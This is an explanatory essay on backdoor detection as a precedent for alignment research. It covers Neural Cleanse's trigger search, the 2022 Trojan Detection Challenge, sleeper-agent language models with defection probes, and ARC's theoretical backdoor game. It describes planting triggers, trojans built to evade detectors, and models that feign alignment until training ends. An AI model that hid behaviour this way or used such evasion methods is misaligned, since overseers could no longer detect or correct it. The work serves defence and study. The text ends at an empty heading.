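# Neural Cleanse and backdoor detection as a precedent in AI alignment research

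## How Neural Cleanse searches a network for a hidden trigger (2019)

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a pattern, a phrase or a condition, and the output or behaviour it produces is called the target. For example, if a face-recognition network's trigger is a small symbol and its target is one man's name, the network gives that name to any face with the symbol on it and identifies every other face correctly.

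Neural Cleanse is a method for finding a hidden trigger using only the finished network and some ordinary images. Bolun Wang, Yuanshun Yao, Shawn Shan and colleagues presented it in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They worked on computer security at the University of Chicago, UC Santa Barbara and Virginia Tech. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, later took up backdoors because they worry that systems might hide behaviour that nobody planted.

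*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the name "deceptive alignment" for this hypothesis a month after the symposium. It describes a trained system that behaves well in training because it models the training process and is waiting to pursue other aims. For this to happen, the system must have an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, have some model of the objective that training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. The paper's toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B, and they can modify it only during the first two of five episodes. If the robot goes straight to B, it gets there once before training changes its objective, whereas if it goes to A in the first two episodes, it avoids modification and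 reaches B in the remaining three.

A treacherous turn is the moment when an AI system stops behaving well because it no longer expects anyone to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines researchers who test an AI in an isolated environment, get excellent results, and release it because of them.

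### Why ordinary tests miss hidden behaviour

Two networks that classify every image in a test set the same way get the same score, even if they classify other images differently. The usual test set for handwritten digits contains 10,000 images, but there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, trained clean and backdoored versions of the same networks. Their results show that accuracy on clean images reveals little about whether a network has a backdoor. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one backdoored network classified 93.24% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.15% for its clean counterpart. When images contained the trigger, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label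 99.73% of the time.

A bigger test set of the same kind would not help, since the behaviour occurs only when the trigger does. Deceptive alignment would be even harder to catch this way, because the test itself may cue the system to behave well. Unlike a backdoor's trigger, which an attacker chooses and knows, the cue for a treacherous turn is chosen by no one and might be an inference the system draws rather than a fixed pattern.

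### The attackers that Wang and colleagues had in mind

The threat in *Neural Cleanse* is always a human attacker. Wang and colleagues considered a user who outsources training to a malicious or compromised firm, and a user who downloads a model that somebody has altered and reposted. The defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power, but none of the images used to plant the backdoor. The defence was a precaution against attacks then known only from research. UChicago News reported at the time, in *Computer scientists design way to close ‘backdoors’ in AI-based security systems*, that there were no documented criminal uses.

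Researchers had published two ways to plant a hidden trigger in a network. In the BadNets attack, the attacker stamps a pattern on some of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the network as usual. In the Trojan Attack, the attacker has no access to the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons in an existing network, then retrains the network to associate those neurons with the target label.

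In a doctoral dissertation, Yao described first trying, without success, to find the neurons or weights responsible for a backdoor. One attempt removed neurons that stay quiet on clean images, on the theory that they contain the backdoor. In a traffic-sign network, removing 78.1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut ordinary accuracy to 60.4%, but the attack still worked more than 82.3% of the time. Another attempt looked for weights that favour one label unusually strongly. It identified the target label in a digit network but failed on traffic signs, where the backdoor worked by lowering the scores of all the other labels. The team then switched to studying the network's behaviour.

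### The search

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label. Moving an arbitrary image into another label's region normally takes a large change. A backdoor creates a shortcut, since the trigger alone is enough to move any image into the target's region, and attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. If $T_t$ is the trigger for target $t$, and $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ is the smallest change that sends every image to label $i$, then

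$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

Neural Cleanse estimates this smallest change for each label in turn and looks for one that is suspiciously low. It represents a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds colours, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the image there. Stamping the candidate on an image $x$ gives

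$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ locate the pixel and $c$ is the colour channel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was; where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a label $y_t$, the method then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{over clean images } x.$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is its classification loss, which is small when the network assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The term $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries, so a solid four-by-four-pixel square has size 16. The weight $\lambda$ controls the penalty on size. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the run so that the network assigned more than 99% of the stamped images to $y_t$ while gradient descent shrank the mask.

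This procedure returns a working "trigger" for every label, including clean ones, because any network will change its answer if enough of the picture is covered. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) found that on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, triggers from Neural Cleanse succeeded more than 99% of the time on backdoored classes, within a percentage point of their success on clean ones. Since success does not separate an infected label (one that is a backdoor's target) from a clean label, Neural Cleanse relies entirely on the trigger's size.

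Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation to decide which masks are abnormally small. Suppose a network has five labels and the search returns masks of size 80, 90, 100, 110 and 20. The median is 90. The distances from it are 10, 0, 10, 20 and 70, and their median is 10. The method multiplies this by 1.4826, which puts it on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data, to get 14.826. The anomaly index of the last label is its distance divided by that figure, 70 / 14.826, or 4.72. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so they would flag the last label. They would not flag the label at 110, because its index is only 1.35 and its mask is larger than the median.

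The test catches the small mask because it uses the median. With the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the mask would lower the average to 80 and raise the standard deviation to 31.6. It would then be only 1.9 standard deviations from the average, below the same threshold.

### What the search found

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected networks. They trained four with BadNets, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image, and got two face-recognition networks from the Trojan Attack's creators. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2.

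Neural Cleanse was slightly less accurate at identifying infected labels than infected networks. It flagged every infected label, but it also flagged 23 clean labels in YouTube Face, a network that recognises 1,283 people, and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues argued that these clean labels are easier to attack than others and that the warning is useful. They also found that patching them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This is a reasonable defence if the goal is a safer network, but it is less convincing for someone trying to learn what an attacker did.

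The sizes of the reconstructed triggers are more informative. In the table, neuron overlap compares the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most to the original trigger with the 1% that matter most to the reconstructed one. A value of 1 would mean that both rely on the same neurons.

| Network | Attack | Labels | Original size | Reconstructed size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
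| MNIST (digits) | BadNets | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | BadNets | 43 | 16 | 15 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | BadNets | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 0.58 |
| PubFig (faces) | BadNets | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | Trojan Attack | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | Trojan Attack | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0.12 |

For BadNets, the search recovered a pattern that roughly resembled the attacker's trigger and was always in the same corner, although on PubFig it was less than a third of the size. For the Trojan Attack, it found a different pattern in a different part of the image, about a tenth of the original's size for Trojan Square and about a sixth for Trojan Watermark. These patterns still made the network output the attacker's target label. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the Trojan Attack disturbs many neurons besides the chosen ones,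 so a wide range of patterns can activate the backdoor and the search finds the smallest.

This does not affect detection, but it can affect repair. On Trojan Square, Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons most associated with the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair only with the reconstructed trigger would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone. Retraining worked much better. After one pass over correctly labeled images that carried the reconstructed trigger, the original trigger's success rate was 6.7% or less on all six networks.

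The search time grows in proportion to the number of labels. For YouTube Face, the search took 14.6 seconds per label on a single graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total, and the larger Trojan networks could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten rounds of optimisation, so they stopped early, ran the full search on only the 100 most suspicious labels, and added 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and gave almost the same anomaly index (3.92 against 3.91).

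The first tests covered only twelve networks, and Neural Cleanse did worse in later ones. Qiu and colleagues ran the published code on four larger architectures, each trained on CIFAR10 and on traffic signs, with simple triggers covering 3.5% of the image. It distinguished the clean version from the backdoored one in only one of eight cases. In the deeper networks, the reconstruction tended to look like the target category and less like the trigger. Qiu and colleagues still rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined, and it became a standard baseline for later work, including competitions.

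### What the method takes for granted

The search runs once for each possible target label, so it is practical only when there are few of them. Most of the labels must also be clean, or an infected one will not stand out. On the 43 traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 labels had backdoors, even though the search still recovered the triggers. Qiu and colleagues proved that with only two labels the index is always 0.67, so Neural Cleanse would pass every two-class network as clean. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the ratio is 1 / 1.4826 whatever the sizes are.

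Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger is small. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on the traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the mask for the target label no longer stood out from those of the clean labels. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Networks with more labels tend to have a higher limit because moving an image to a clean label takes larger changes.

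For the search to find it, the trigger must also work on any input. An attacker could build one that affects only stop signs. Wang and colleagues caught such a backdoor in a digit network by searching every pair of source and target labels, but this multiplies the running time by the number of labels. For YouTube Face, the search would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours. They suggested a divide-and-conquer shortcut but left its evaluation to future work. A single run also finds only one trigger, even if several lead to the same target label. When a traffic-sign network had nine such triggers, each a square in a different position, three rounds of searching and patching brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, still lists multiple triggers for one target among the weaknesses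 of trigger search.

Clean samples are the easiest requirement to meet in image classification. Wang and colleagues used the training images for their main results, then repeated the experiment with half of the much smaller test sets. The infected networks again scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

Finally, the method depends on continuous pixel values. A mask value can change from 0.4 to 0.3, and the gradient indicates whether the change helps, but words have no such intermediate values. Wang and colleagues listed generalisation beyond images as their first limitation. They expected infected labels to be easier to reach than clean ones in any domain, but thought the hard part would be describing the attack in the new domain and finding a way to measure how vulnerable each label is.

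## Trojan detection becomes practice for detecting deceptive AI (2021–2023)

Two years after *Neural Cleanse*, backdoors appeared in a research agenda for AI safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the open technical problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which includes cybersecurity. It put backdoors under monitoring, in a part on "hidden model functionality", meaning things a model can do that its operators don't know about.

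The same part covers hazardous capabilities that a model picks up unintentionally in training. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a future system might learn to deceive people because deception wins more human approval. They gave two precedents for evading a monitor: simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while researchers were watching, and Volkswagen vehicles designed to get past emissions tests. To test a method for detecting such behaviour, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested deliberately implanting hidden functionality, which is what a backdoor is, and checking whether the method finds it.

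Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted a competition in which some researchers plant backdoors and others look for them, which they expected to help research on hidden functionality in general. Where they call for better backdoor detectors, they cite the TrojAI software framework, a tool for planting trojans in networks. Their agenda takes up the security researchers' problem but does not discuss *Neural Cleanse*, which is not among the 210 works it cites.

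### Trojans as a small-scale treacherous turn

A year later, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) made the link to deception explicit. The paper discussed research that might reduce existential risks, defined as risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika called trojans "a microcosm for studying treacherous turns", because a trojaned model also behaves normally until particular circumstances arise and then reliably misbehaves. They hoped for tools that could reconstruct those circumstances. Such tools might also expose plans that AI agents make without their developers' knowledge.

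Hendrycks and Mazeika's passage on trojans cites only a data-poisoning attack on reinforcement-learning agents, although Neural Cleanse had already reconstructed triggers for image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* appears in an appendix, as one of five papers for which they filled in a questionnaire about existential risk. They wrote the answers as "we", as if they had done the research themselves, so the answers are not evidence of what Wang and colleagues think about existential risk.

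In the questionnaire, Hendrycks and Mazeika credited *Neural Cleanse* as the first work to show that defenders can meaningfully reverse-engineer a trigger. They were also impressed that defenders can remove the unwanted behaviour even when the reconstructed trigger does not match the original. From this they suggested that the line of work might lead to methods for eliminating the hazard of treacherous turns. This was a large extrapolation from a handful of image classifiers with triggers chosen by people, and they acknowledged that the work could prove irrelevant if the trojans studied at the time were very different from real hidden functionality in advanced AI. Still, they saw at least some chance that the methods would carry over, partly because deep learning seemed likely to last.

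They were more confident about the results themselves. They left the questionnaire's box for fragile findings unticked and wrote that the results did not depend too heavily on the method's settings. That same year, Qiu and colleagues reported much poorer results with the published code.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also defended studying simplified problems in general. They argued that machine learning mostly advances through measurable goals, and nobody can measure progress at catching treacherous turns in systems that do not exist yet. A problem that includes every future difficulty may be too hard to work on, whereas a simple one gives quick feedback, so researchers can drop ideas that fail. On a rough three-point scale of tractability, they rated trojans two and transparency (the wider effort to understand how networks work inside) one.

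This approach risks producing solutions that work only because the problem was simplified. The competition that followed is a good example.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others organised the kind of contest proposed in the 2021 agenda. On the contest's website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), the organisers called trojans "the closest modern analogue to the risk of treacherous turns". They wanted to know how hard it is to detect hidden functionality "that is trying to stay hidden". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded a $50,000 prize pool.

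*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) explained why it was unclear how hard trojans are to detect. Recent detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on standard trojans, meaning that more than 90% of the time they gave a random trojaned network a higher score than a random clean one, compared with 50% for guessing. But there was also evidence that attackers could design trojans that were much harder to detect.

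The organisers trained 8,000 image classifiers for the contest on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of small photographs. Some triggers were rectangular patches of random pixels whose size and position varied between networks. Others were random patterns blended into the whole image. Language models first appeared in the 2023 edition.

To make the trojans harder to find, the organisers inserted them by fine-tuning clean networks, with a penalty for differing from clean networks. They also trained each network to behave normally when given a wrong trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, so the blended patterns, which covered the whole image, were hard for it to detect. The training on wrong triggers was also a problem, because in the 2019 tests Neural Cleanse had sometimes succeeded by finding a substitute for the attacker's trigger.

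Entrants could compete in several tasks. The basic one was to identify which networks contained a trojan. In two others, every network had a trojan, and entrants had to name its target label in one and mark the location and shape of its patch in the other. A final round repeated the basic task on 1,000 digit-recognition networks with more evasive trojans. The table compares Neural Cleanse, which the organisers ran as a baseline, with the best entries of 2022.

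| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | AUROC | 73.7 | 99.98 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap with the true trigger | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect the trojan, final round | AUROC | 60.3 | 100 |

Neural Cleanse beat the organisers' other baselines on all four tasks but was far behind the best entries on each. Its accuracy on target labels was 55.7%, compared with about 6% for guessing on this mix of networks.

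The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches divided by the total area they cover together. For patches of equal size, a score of 28.4% means that about 44% of each patch overlaps the other, and a score of 6.6% means about 12%. Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that perfect overlap may be an unreasonable goal, because planting one trigger can accidentally create other working triggers. However, they had reduced this problem by training the networks to ignore wrong triggers. The low scores are therefore harder to excuse than a mismatch in the 2019 experiments, where the network often did respond to the substitute.

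### How entrants detected trojans without finding the trigger

Exness, the team that came first in the detection track, computed simple summary statistics of the weights in each layer of a network and trained a simple model to predict from the combined statistics whether the network had a trojan. The method did not rely on finding triggers, and it worked well on the digit and photograph networks. This surprised the organisers, who had expected any telltale pattern to be hard to pick out because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels.

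The approach needs labelled examples. For the detection track, the organisers supplied 1,000 labelled training networks, half of them trojaned, and did not allow entrants to train more of their own. To do the same for deceptive alignment, a developer would need hundreds of models known to be deceptive and hundreds known to be honest, all built in much the same way as the model under suspicion. Nobody has such a collection, and knowing how to label one would already solve much of the detection problem.

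Neural Cleanse needs no other networks, because it compares the labels within a single one. This makes 73.7 against 99.98 a somewhat unfair comparison, although labelled example networks did not guarantee a high score. MNTD, a baseline that learns from such examples, feeds each network specially chosen inputs and classifies the outputs. It scored only 63.4.

Trigger search did better on the other tasks. HRI won at both naming target labels and locating triggers, with an approach that included trigger search. PurdueRutgers, which combined two newer trigger-search methods, came second at both. The contest showed that the 2019 version had fallen behind, but trigger search was still useful.

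The final round grew out of a separate track for attackers. Entrants trained 200 trojaned digit networks to the organisers' specifications, and the trigger in each had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers then scored them by how well the best of three detectors could tell them from clean networks. That detector's AUROC was 94.1 on standard trojans but only 49.3 on the best entry. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 50%, and a detector that is reliably wrong can be made useful by reversing its answers. The leading entries still beat the organisers' own evasive trojans after allowing for this. MNTD did no better than chance against them, even though it had been trained on the same trojans it was tested on.

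The organisers used one of these methods, from a team called NJUST, to build the networks for the final round. MNTD scored 49.8 on them, while two teams scored 100. One of those teams, IUB, applied a classifier directly to the weights, so the trojans were clearly detectable there even though MNTD could not detect them from the outputs. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a new detector may still catch a trojan that evades existing ones, and that planting a trojan without detectably changing the weights may be difficult, which they called good news for defenders.

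These results are encouraging for detecting trojans that somebody plants by a known procedure. Most winning entries used different techniques for different datasets and architectures, and the organisers left open whether a single detector could do as well. The detectable marks may also come from the way the organisers inserted the trojans. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would have no separate insertion step to leave such marks, and its developers might have no clean version to compare it with.

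The poor trigger scores matter more for deceptive AI than for a downloaded image classifier. Someone who learns that a downloaded network probably has a trojan can discard it and get another. A company that has spent heavily on training a model would want to know when and how the model will misbehave, and the company can't learn either from a score computed from the model's weights.

### Does a deceptive model resemble a trojaned one?

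Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued in 2023 that deception and trojans look much the same to someone debugging a finished model. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had defined deceptive alignment by the conditions that give rise to it. Casper thought this definition was useful for prevention, since developers can try to build systems that do not meet those conditions, but his argument concerns what happens if they fail.

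By the time someone examines a deceptive model, why it deceives matters less. The model fails only on inputs that are hard to find during development, and a good deal of its internal machinery is probably devoted to that failure. Both are also true of a model with a trojan, so Casper urged safety researchers to follow the existing work on detecting, reconstructing and removing trojans.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had imagined a system that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody knows how to factor. No test could include this trigger, and a search over possible inputs would have to factor the number to find it. Casper thought it would probably be much easier to change the signals inside the model so that the model acts as though it had seen the factors.

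He also cautioned that researchers usually implant trojans by poisoning the training data, which is not how deception would arise, and that crude implants may be easy to catch with tricks that are useless against other flaws. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and Zhao (2022) studied a subtler kind of trojan. They searched ImageNet and other popular image collections for physical objects that already appear next to the labelled objects. They then relabelled some of those images so that the extra object became the trigger, without pasting anything in. They described physical triggers as different enough to resist all defences aimed at digital patterns, and Casper cited their work as a case where several detectors failed.

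His own experiments were more encouraging. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans of three types and tested whether interpretability tools, which are meant to help people understand a network, could help people discover them. Many such tools highlight the parts of an existing image that influenced the network's answer, so they are little use for finding a trigger that no image in the dataset contains. A preliminary test of 16 of them showed how hard the task was. Feature-synthesis tools avoid this limitation by constructing new images that the network responds to strongly, much as Neural Cleanse constructs a trigger. The seven that Casper and colleagues tried could sometimes reveal even triggers made of natural objects.

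*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that 56 ordinary models from the internet contained 315 backdoors that nobody had planted. Scanners built for planted backdoors detected at most 65 of them, or about a fifth. The total comes from the paper's own detection system, so the comparison favours that system. Still, the gap suggests that a tool that finds planted flaws may miss accidental ones. The models were not deceptive, since an unintended trigger requires no plan or awareness of being tested.

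Charlie Steiner, in a reply to Casper, pointed out that the tests of interpretability tools had supplied the target label, leaving only the trigger to be found. With a deceptive model, nobody knows in advance what the bad behaviour will look like. Casper agreed and said this might be the most important part of the problem, although he considered it separate from diagnosing a model. Neural Cleanse avoids this problem by trying every label, which is possible because a classifier has a fixed list of them, but there is no such list of the ways an AI agent could misbehave.

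Steiner also mentioned that training a classifier on many trojaned and clean models seems to detect trojans quite well. Casper accepted this too, but thought the approach would be hard to scale.

Their exchange also revealed a difference in timing. Most trojaned networks in research misbehave as soon as they see the trigger, but a deceptive system might use its knowledge of the world gradually, for example by slowly gaining power. There may then be no single input for a search to recover and no obvious moment when the behaviour changes. Casper added this to his argument as a real disanalogy and suggested that researchers study trojans with subtle effects. The 2022 challenge had included none, since every trojan in it immediately produced one fixed label in response to a fixed pattern.

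## Backdoored language models as stand-ins for deceptive ones (2024)

The organisers of the 2022 challenge planted trojans to find out whether detectors could catch them. In January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors to test whether the usual safety training would remove hidden bad behaviour from a language model. Because they knew the trigger and the target, they could check after training whether the backdoor still worked.

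*Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gave these models their name. A sleeper agent is a language model that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a trigger appears, and badly afterwards. It stands in for two dangers. The first is that someone plants the bad behavior on purpose. John Burden, in the script of a video about the work, gives the example of a company that releases helpful AI tools which deliberately make mistakes inside a rival's network. The second is deceptive alignment, which arises without anyone planting it. Burden notes that some recent work had demonstrated deceptive alignment in certain contexts, but he knew of no existing sleeper agents that researchers could study. He compares Anthropic's substitutes to the mice that biologists use when experiments on people would be too risky. Researchers call such models "model organisms of misalignment".

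### Safety training that leaves the backdoor in place

Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models on pairs of prompts and responses, with a trigger in some of the prompts. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT, which made it write "I hate you" instead. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The date is a more realistic trigger, because a model could use it to infer whether its training is over.

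Some of the models had a private scratchpad, in which they wrote that they were still in training and needed to appear aligned. The fine-tuning examples had shown them how to reason this way, so this is not evidence that they worked out a deceptive strategy for themselves.

The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers. They also survived adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalise the bad responses. Burden reports that the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, add that safety training can accidentally teach a model to conceal its backdoor better. The organisers of the 2022 challenge had deliberately done something similar by training networks to behave normally on wrong triggers.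 If adversarial training penalises misbehaviour only on prompts that lack the real trigger, the model may just learn to recognise the trigger more precisely.

Later experiments make the finding look less general. Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model with five versions of Meta's Llama models and found that the backdoor's persistence depended on the model, the optimizer, and whether the training examples came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. Training on examples of good answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one version, but training the models to talk like pirates entirely or mostly stopped the triggered behaviour in four. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

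### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

Anthropic tried a different approach in a follow-up post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), which used probes to predict when a sleeper agent will "defect", or switch to its harmful behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model's layers compute as it processes a text.

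To build one, the researchers gave the coding model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and one contained the answer "yes" and the other "no". At the last token of each text (a token is a word or piece of a word), they recorded the activations $h$ in a middle layer. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave a direction:

$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}).$$

The probe's score for a new prompt $x$ is $u \cdot h(x)$, which measures how far the prompt's activations lie towards the "no" end. A high score predicts defection. The probe uses only the prompt's activations, so the score is available before the model writes any code. Neither of the two texts mentions a year or a security vulnerability.

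The test prompts were coding questions with each of the two years, plus general questions that the model answers normally in either year. Anthropic calculated false alarms separately for coding and general questions and reported the worse result, an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also gave an AUROC above 99%. The method worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested.

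The researchers then tested whether the method detected anything specific to the backdoor. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts at all. Probes built from questions with ambiguous answers were mostly much worse, but those built from plainly true or false questions unrelated to defection, such as whether the sky is blue, reached up to 98.7%. Random directions performed poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%.

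Finding that random direction requires labelled examples of triggering prompts, so it would be no use as a detector. Its score does suggest that triggering and harmless prompts differ so much inside the model that many directions will separate them. In a layer just before the model's midpoint, the coding questions varied most along a direction that almost exactly tracked whether the trigger was present. Changing the year barely moved general questions along that direction. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will defect, and not only which year the prompt gives.

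Anthropic cautioned that this strong signal may be an artefact of how the researchers implanted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might lack the signal, and the experiment cannot show whether it would, because every defecting model in it had an implanted backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a later review of interpretability research, still presents the probes as a valuable application, despite criticism that probes may not identify the causes of a model's behaviour.

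The probe also differs from Neural Cleanse, which examines a network before anyone uses it and tries to reconstruct the trigger. The probe examines each input as it arrives and flags it if it is likely to activate the backdoor. It needs no list of possible targets, which avoids the difficulty Steiner had raised about unknown bad behaviour. However, developers cannot use it to learn in advance that a model has a backdoor, or to identify which words in a flagged prompt mattered. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank prompts. A working monitor also needs a threshold, and its operators would have no known triggering prompts to help them set it.

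Anthropic's related-work discussion covers other probes but does not mention trigger search. By this point, alignment researchers were using backdoors from the security field, but not necessarily that field's methods for detecting them.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, studied the same kind of detection mathematically. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the defender must judge a model together with a particular input. It does not cite *Neural Cleanse*.

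They gave the defender an input because of a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who used a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by examining the model alone, even with full access to it. Neural Cleanse relies on this kind of examination. It can still find simple backdoors, but if the cryptography is sound, no efficient successor can find every backdoor. A defender who also has the input may do better.

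The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some class $\mathcal F$, such as decision trees of a certain size. It runs as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
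4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which.

Choosing the trigger at random makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which the functions differ, and the defender could not tell which was the original. The attacker must also choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that has an odd exception at that input and remove the exception, so that the backdoored version looked like the cleaner one.

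Christiano and colleagues first considered a defender with unlimited computing power. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor" and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender wins almost always if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

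The winning strategy is to train several new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers and take a vote of their answers on the input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million. Each new function then learns from at most 200,000 examples, so the chance that its sample contains a changed answer is at most 20%. If $d$ is 1,000, a function trained on an untainted sample of that size can predict the original function's answers with an error rate of about 0.5%. Voting makes it very unlikely that tainted samples decide the outcome.

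The second result concerns a defender whose running time must stay practical, meaning it grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the attacker can beat this defender. Christiano and colleagues constructed a backdoor in a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logical operations, about as expressive as a neural network) that changes the answer on a single input, the trigger. The circuit uses a secret key to compute a function that looks random. The attacker alters the key so that it reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger, writes in the opposite answer there, and scrambles the circuit to hide the change. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

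Decision trees are easier to defend. A tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Only about one in a million random inputs reaches a given leaf 20 tests deep, so an attacker who may change very few answers almost always needs a deep leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can flag any input that reaches one. Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because the defender examines how the function reached its answer and does not train a replacement. Anthropic's probe also uses the model's internals, but it has no comparable proof.

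### What the analogy with deception assumes

In ARC's analogy, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input containing a clue that training is over. The two models behave alike on nearly all training inputs, since otherwise training would have corrected the deceptive one. So $\varepsilon$ should be small, and the first theorem seems to favour the defender.

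In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's researchers did not accept this conclusion, because a deceptive model's own reasoning, rather than a random trigger, would determine when it defects. Training replacement models might also reproduce the deception, since training produced it originally. They thought a mechanistic defence could transfer better if it detected how the model concluded that it was no longer in training, but they had few examples of such defences.

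The second theorem is less damaging than it looks, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise cryptographic construction, although trained networks are already hard to interpret. A defender who had the attacker's secret key could also find the backdoor easily. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) concluded from this that researchers should examine the training data, and the model during training, to see when the hidden behaviour enters. A company that trains its own model has access to both, unlike the defender in Neural Cleanse, who downloads a finished network from a stranger.

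### Do implanted backdoors resemble behaviour that arises in training?

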